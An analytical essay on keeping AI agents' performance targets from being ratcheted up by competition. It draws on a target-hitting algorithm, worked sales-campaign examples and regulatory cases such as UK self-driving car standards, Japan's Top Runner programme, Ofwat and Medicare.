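An exact target blocks this route more directly, because an agent that earns 100 misses a target of 60 just as one that earns 20 does. The algorithm by Dima and colleagues extends the idea to tasks with many steps and uncertain results.

Before the task starts, the algorithm works out which average totals the agent can reach from each possible situation. If the target is among them, some policy can meet it. The agent then picks an action and sets a target for what should follow. If its preferred action would put the average off target, it sometimes takes another action that pulls the average back. After seeing the outcome, it converts the remaining target into one it can reach from the new situation, and repeats the process until the task ends.

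Suppose the agent has two months and a target of 120 in total. In the first month it picks a campaign that earns 40 or 80 with equal probability. In the second it can choose from the usual ten campaigns, which earn 10 to 100. Its expected total can be anything from 70 to 160, and 120 lies five-ninths of the way up that range. The algorithm sets the second month's target the same fraction of the way from 10 to 100, which is 60. The final total is 100 or 140, and the average is 120. The agent aims for 60 in the second month whether the first went well or badly, so a bad month doesn't lead it to gamble.

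Dima and colleagues prove that the expected result falls within the set of acceptable values if the agent's model of its environment is correct, the set overlaps with what the agent can reach, and the task is finite and never returns to an earlier situation. An acceptable result might be ten pieces of fruit bought for no more than €1 each. The set can also have only a lower limit, which makes the agent a kind of satisficer at first. But the algorithm shrinks the set as the task proceeds, so later steps may have an upper limit as well.

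However, the operator sets the target, and the proof holds for any achievable target. At a target of 98, the agent has to run the misleading campaign at least 80% of the time, since the next best option earns only 90. At 100, it has to run that campaign every time, so the algorithm guarantees that the agent maximizes. The design prevents the agent from overshooting its target but does not stop the operator from raising the target each time a rival succeeds.

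The algorithm already calculates the range of possible results, so the agent's seller could add a limit, such as refusing any target in the top fifth of that range. For the ten campaigns, that means anything above 82. The operator could then no longer push the agent to its best campaign, whatever the operator's rivals earned. But a client that wants a target of 100 can buy from a seller without such a limit, so the limit will last only if competing sellers adopt it or a regulator requires it.

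## Targets anchored outside the competition

An external anchor is a basis for a target whose value does not change when a competitor improves. A proposed anchor can be tested by recalculating the target with one competitor's result improved by 10 and everything else unchanged. If the target moves, the anchor is not external, even if a regulator publishes it.

A target that falls when competitors do worse also depends on them. Some standards stay fixed for years and then catch up with the competition at the next revision, so the test has to cover revisions as well as the years between them.

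### A limit derived from need

Suppose a client receives 1,000 customer-service cases a month and its own staff can handle 400. It needs an agent to resolve the other 600, so the agent's target is 60%. If a competing agent starts to resolve 80%, the client still needs 60%. The target changes only if the client's staffing or caseload changes.

The US limit on nitrate in drinking water is an example of a target anchored outside the competition. Too much nitrate can stop a baby's blood from carrying enough oxygen. A 1951 survey of such cases found none where the water contained less than 10 milligrams of nitrate per litre, measured as nitrogen. The US Public Health Service recommended that figure as a limit in 1962, and the Environmental Protection Agency made it binding in the 1970s. A water company at 9 milligrams complies and has no legal reason to go lower, even if a neighbouring company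 gets down to 2. Regulators could raise or lower the limit, but they would base the change on evidence about health.

Some needs are less independent. If the client's own competitors start to answer customers within a minute, the client's customers may come to expect the same, and the client then needs a faster agent.

### Careful and competent human drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles. A manufacturer that halves its crash rate doesn't raise either target for its rivals, because the first depends on human drivers and the second on the safety of roads without such vehicles.

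The standard grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart. They put forward three options: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer overall than the average human driver. All three compare machines with people, but the average is the least stable. If the worst drivers were the first to switch to self-driving cars, the average of the remaining drivers would improve, so the standard would rise as the industry succeeded.

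The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) proposes the lowest level the Act allows, equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers. This is above the average driver's level, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. When the previous government proposed much the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

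The paper also shows how a strong competitor can create pressure to raise an anchored target. It cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. If Britain required vehicles to match the best rival, it would have to set the limit close to 15% of the human rate. Some respondents called the proposed standard unambitious given what the vehicles can do. The Department kept it because nobody had defined a higher standard, and because going beyond the planned United Nations rules would delay vehicles that should make roads safer. The UN body adopted those rules on 24 June 2026 with the same human benchmark, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

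The standard has had no measurable effect on safety yet, because ministers can't authorise vehicles under the Act until the statement takes effect. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, supports the proposed level and notes that Parliament must still approve the final text.

The required safety level could later rise or fall, but not below that of careful and competent driving, because the Act's aims also apply to revisions. Changing the standard will be easier than introducing it, since both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, whereas a revision takes effect after 40 days unless one House objects.

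The Department describes careful driving through behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because small early deployments won't produce enough data to check one. That is a reasonable choice, but it makes the anchor harder to keep fixed. An assessor who has watched hundreds of excellent self-driving cars may come to regard their driving as merely careful, and nobody could detect the change by checking a published number.

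### Japan's Top Runner programme

A government ministry sets Japan's energy efficiency standards for appliances and cars, but the targets are not anchored outside the competition because they depend on manufacturers' own products. According to *Top Runner Program* (2015), the official guide, officials start from the most efficient product on the market and add the technical progress they expect. Each manufacturer must then reach that level in a target year three to ten years away. If one company launches a more efficient air conditioner just before officials set the standard, every company's target rises. A launch just afterwards doesn't affect the targets until the next revision.

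The programme began after Japan revised its energy law in 1998. Before that, officials set average standards using information from manufacturers. According to the guide, this may have saved less energy than hoped because it left so much to the manufacturers. The programme started with 11 products, and Kim (2025) counts 32 in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*. The table combines Kim's figures with earlier ones from Japan's Energy Conservation Center (ECCJ, 2006) for three products that went through more than one period.

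| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television sets | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Television sets | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

The guide lists 26 such results. Manufacturers beat the forecast in 22 of them, matched it in one and fell short in three. This is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement the programme caused. Efficiency would have improved somewhat without it, and a forecast is easy to beat if the industry that helps to prepare it is cautious.

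The programme eases the pressure on manufacturers in several ways. A manufacturer has to meet the level only on average across the units it ships in a category, so it can keep selling a popular but less efficient model if it sells enough efficient ones. Officials also exclude specialty goods, such as custom-made products and models sold at a loss to improve a company's image, so that an unusual product doesn't set the target for everyone. But after each target year, officials review the standard with the aim of raising it. A standard could in principle fall if the best product left the market, though companies that have already reached a level have little reason to go back. In practice the targets work much like a ratchet, with long pauses between increases.

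### Water companies and their best quarter

Ofwat regulates the water companies of England and Wales, which are regional monopolies. Every five years it sets service levels for them. A company that beats a level can charge its customers more, and one that misses it has to return money.

In its 2014 review, Ofwat set the common levels at the upper quartile of companies' past results. Ofwat's *Reference of the PR19 final determinations* (2020) reports that companies already exceeded 15% of these levels in the year before the period began, and 21% in its first year. By 2018–19 they had met 63% of all their commitments, and they earned a net £112 million in incentive payments between 2015 and 2019. Ofwat concluded that the levels had been too easy.

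In the 2019 review, Ofwat asked companies to forecast the upper quartile for three commitments: interruptions to the water supply, pollution incidents and sewage flooding inside homes. It used those forecasts as a starting point for the common levels. This is an unusual way to base a target on rivals, because the target can rise when competitors only promise to improve. Anglian Water objected that four companies had forecast interruptions of under four minutes per customer, although only one of them had managed less than twelve minutes in any year of the period then under way. Ofwat replied that companies had little reason to promise too much, because they would be held to the resulting levels. It set the level for interruptions at five minutes by 2024–25, which the trade magazine Utility Week reported as a 53% cut for Thames Water.

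Ofwat's *PR24 redeterminations* explains that the regulator used the median company as its general benchmark for common levels in the 2024 review. Like the upper quartile, the median doesn't change when the leader pulls further ahead. Ofwat kept the level for interruptions at five minutes without adjusting it to recent results, partly because eight companies had met it at some point between 2020 and 2024. Several companies then asked the Competition and Markets Authority to decide their cases. Its *Water PR24 References* (2026) uses the industry median and the latest results to set a new starting level for interruptions, which allows more minutes. So Ofwat's levels have been both tightened and eased, though this easing came only after companies had disputed the decision.

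Performance under these rules was mixed. Ofwat reports industry-wide improvements in leakage and flooding inside homes. But Thames Water and Severn Trent had similar records on interruptions in 2018–19, and five years later Severn Trent's was much better. Serious pollution incidents in England rose 60%, to 75, in 2024, according to the Environment Agency's *Water and sewerage companies in England*. A common level evidently does not bring every company up to it. Weather, money and the age of the pipes also affect these figures, so they don't show how much the targets achieved.

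### Hospitals graded against each other

Medicare began its value-based purchasing scheme for US hospitals in October 2012. It withholds a share of its payments, now 2%, and redistributes the money according to quality scores. For most measures, a hospital starts to earn achievement points at the median of all hospitals' results in an earlier period, and earns full points at the average of the best tenth.

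Suppose the median hospital score is 70 and the best tenth of hospitals average 90. A hospital that scores 80 gets 5 points out of 10. If other hospitals improve and both figures rise by 4, a score of 80 earns only 3 points. The scheme fails the test, but Medicare publishes the levels in advance, so competitors' improvements this year affect only later years' levels. The levels can also fall if hospitals do worse. Medicare also scores each hospital on improvement over its own past result, and counts the higher of the two scores.

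Even before the next revision, each point is worth less money when other hospitals earn more points, because the total is fixed.

A standard set by rivals' performance doesn't guarantee that performance will rise. In 2017, Andrew Ryan and colleagues compared hospitals in the scheme with small rural hospitals outside it. They found no greater improvement in clinical processes or patients' experience, and a significant fall in deaths for only one of three conditions, pneumonia. Japan's figures look far better, but they have no comparison group, and a company that misses its Top Runner target can face an official order and a fine.

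### A target that is partly anchored

An operator doesn't have to choose between an anchor and its rivals. Suppose two operators each give a weight w to a fixed anchor of 100 and the rest of the weight to the other's last result plus 5%. If both agents hit their targets exactly, the targets stop moving at the level L where

L = 100w + 1.05 × (1 − w) × L

which gives

L = 100w / (1 − 1.05 × (1 − w))

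The table assumes that both agents start at 100.

| Weight on the anchor | Level after 12 reviews | Level where the targets settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 140 | 182 |
| 0.05 | 156 | 2,000 |
| 0.04 | 160 | Never settles |
| 0 | 180 | Never settles |

The targets settle only if 1.05 × (1 − w) is less than 1, so the weight must be above about 0.048. Just above that threshold, the anchor helps little in practice. With a weight of 0.05, the targets take about 277 reviews to cover half the distance to 2,000, and during the first year of monthly reviews they look almost the same as targets that never settle. An operator that wants protection within a year therefore needs a weight much larger than this minimum.

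The threshold depends on how far each operator tries to get ahead. If both ask for 10% more than the other's result, the weight on the anchor must exceed about 0.091. If they only want to match each other, any weight on it eventually brings both back to 100.

When operators respond to each other's results, one anchored operator can be enough to stop an escalation. Suppose A puts half the weight on the anchor, while B asks for 5% more than A's last result. A's target settles at about 111 and B's at about 117. If B's agent instead gains 2 points a month whatever A does, the partial anchor only slows A's pursuit, and A's target still rises by about 1 point a month for as long as B improves.

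A partial anchor gives firmer protection with the ten sales campaigns because no agent can earn more than 100. Suppose the anchor is 60 with a weight of 0.5. Even if the rival earns 100 every month, the target can't exceed 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 105 = 82.5, so the honest campaign that earns 90 is always acceptable. Any weight of at least a third guarantees this, but with a weight of 0.1 the target can reach 100.5, which no campaign can meet.

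### Caps, step limits and review rules

A cap is the highest target that an operator may set. With a cap of 80, three campaigns remain acceptable however well rivals do. Like an anchor, though, a cap has to be independent of rivals' performance. A cap of "no more than 10% above the industry average" is not, because it rises with the industry.

Ofwat's caps are different because they limit how much a company can earn for beating a performance level. Improvement beyond the cap brings no more money, and Ofwat accepts that this weakens incentives. The weaker incentive is useful to an operator that wants its agent's seller to stop at good enough. If the seller's fee per resolved case stops at 600 cases, the seller has no reason to push for 900.

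Limiting how much the target can rise at each review mostly just delays the rise. If the best rival earns 100 and the target can rise by at most 5 per review, it takes at least eight reviews to climb from 60 to 100. Making the steps shrink by a set proportion limits the total rise. If the first step is at most 10 and each later one is at most half the one before, the target rises by less than 20 in total and never reaches 80.

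Fixed review dates do not necessarily reduce how much a target rises. If a rival gains 2 points a month, a yearly review raises the target by 24, the same total as twelve monthly reviews. The larger step also adds a danger, because a jump from 80 to 104 can put the target above every campaign's result at once. Like reporting delays, rare reviews help more when operators respond to each other. They also help when the agent's task ends before the next review, since the agent then has no reason to stockpile for a higher target.

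If a target can be revised down as well as up, a rise caused by a lucky month can be reversed, whereas a rule that only allows increases would make it permanent. Two-way revision offers no protection while rivals keep improving, because nothing triggers a downward revision.

| Brake | Rival improves anyway | Rivals respond to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Stops at the cap | Stops at the cap |
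| Half the weight on an anchor | Slows by about half | Settles near the anchor |
| Same maximum step each time | Limits the speed | Limits the speed |
| Steps that halve each time | Stops | Stops |
| Yearly instead of monthly reviews | Same speed in bigger steps | Much slower |
| Revision in both directions | No effect on the rise | Reverses a rise only if each asks for less than the other achieves |

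The last row assumes that agents hit their targets exactly. Agents with a stop rule overshoot, so their targets can stay high even when both operators ask for less.

### Anchors that are out of date or too low

An anchor that was right when chosen can be wrong twenty years later. The nitrate limit rests on a 1951 survey of one illness in babies. A large Danish study published in 2018 linked nitrate levels well below the limit to bowel cancer. If such findings hold up, the limit should fall, and a rule against ever changing it would do harm. Regulators would be responding to a change in what people need, so the limit could still be independent of how well any water company performs. The client with 1,000 cases can likewise recalculate its 60% whenever its staffing changes.

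Cost makes this separation harder. Suppose a further improvement is worth 10 a month to a client but costs 12, so the client does not ask for it. If a competitor then finds a way to do it for 8, the client has a good reason to raise its target, and that reason came from a competitor. An anchor based on costs and benefits therefore fails the strict test. Unlike a rival-set target, though, it still has a limit, because the client should stop asking for more once the next improvement costs more than it is worth, even if a rival goes on improving.

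A low anchor can also forgo useful performance. Ofwat's 2014 levels let companies collect money for service they were already providing, and a self-driving car that is only as safe as a careful person will cause crashes that a better one would avoid. The problem is partly offset because a minimum leaves everyone free to do better, as Waymo has done without any British standard, but a satisficer may stop at the minimum.

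An operator can give up less by fixing its target at a high level. With a target fixed at 90, the honest campaign stays acceptable and the operator gives up an average of 5 a month, against 20 with a target fixed at 60. The operator can set the target once, at the best honest result, and leave it there. But it has to know what that result is, and setting the target 10 too high would leave only the misleading campaign acceptable. Even a well-placed target does not stop clients from switching to an agent that earns more.

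### Who revises the anchor

Somebody eventually has to revise an anchor, and whoever does so will know what rivals have achieved. In the consultation on self-driving cars, respondents who thought the standard unambitious were already reasoning from what the vehicles can do. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, an article about their law firm's response, suggest a stricter duty to minimise risk. They accept that it may be too ambitious during the first rollout and hope for a higher standard in time. If the standard rises because the vehicles have improved, rivals' performance will have set the target after a long delay.

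Even modest adjustments toward rivals' performance accumulate. Suppose an anchor starts at 60, the best rival earns 100, and the reviser closes a quarter of the gap at each review. The anchor rises to 70, 77.5, 83.1, 87.3 and 90.5, so after five reviews the honest campaign that earns 90 no longer qualifies. This takes five years with yearly reviews and twenty-five years with a review every five years.

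An operator or regulator can reduce this risk by writing down in advance which reasons justify a change. The Automated Vehicles Act sets a floor and requires consultation with industry, road users and road-safety groups, but it sets no ceiling and lists no permitted reasons for a change. Agreement with other countries makes raising the standard somewhat harder, since a higher British standard would impose extra requirements on manufacturers who already meet the UN rules. For a smaller organisation, a simple procedure may work better. The people who revise the target could work out what the client needs and record that number before seeing competitors' results. They would then have to explain any higher target. This procedure won't work for a standard like careful driving, which has no number to record.
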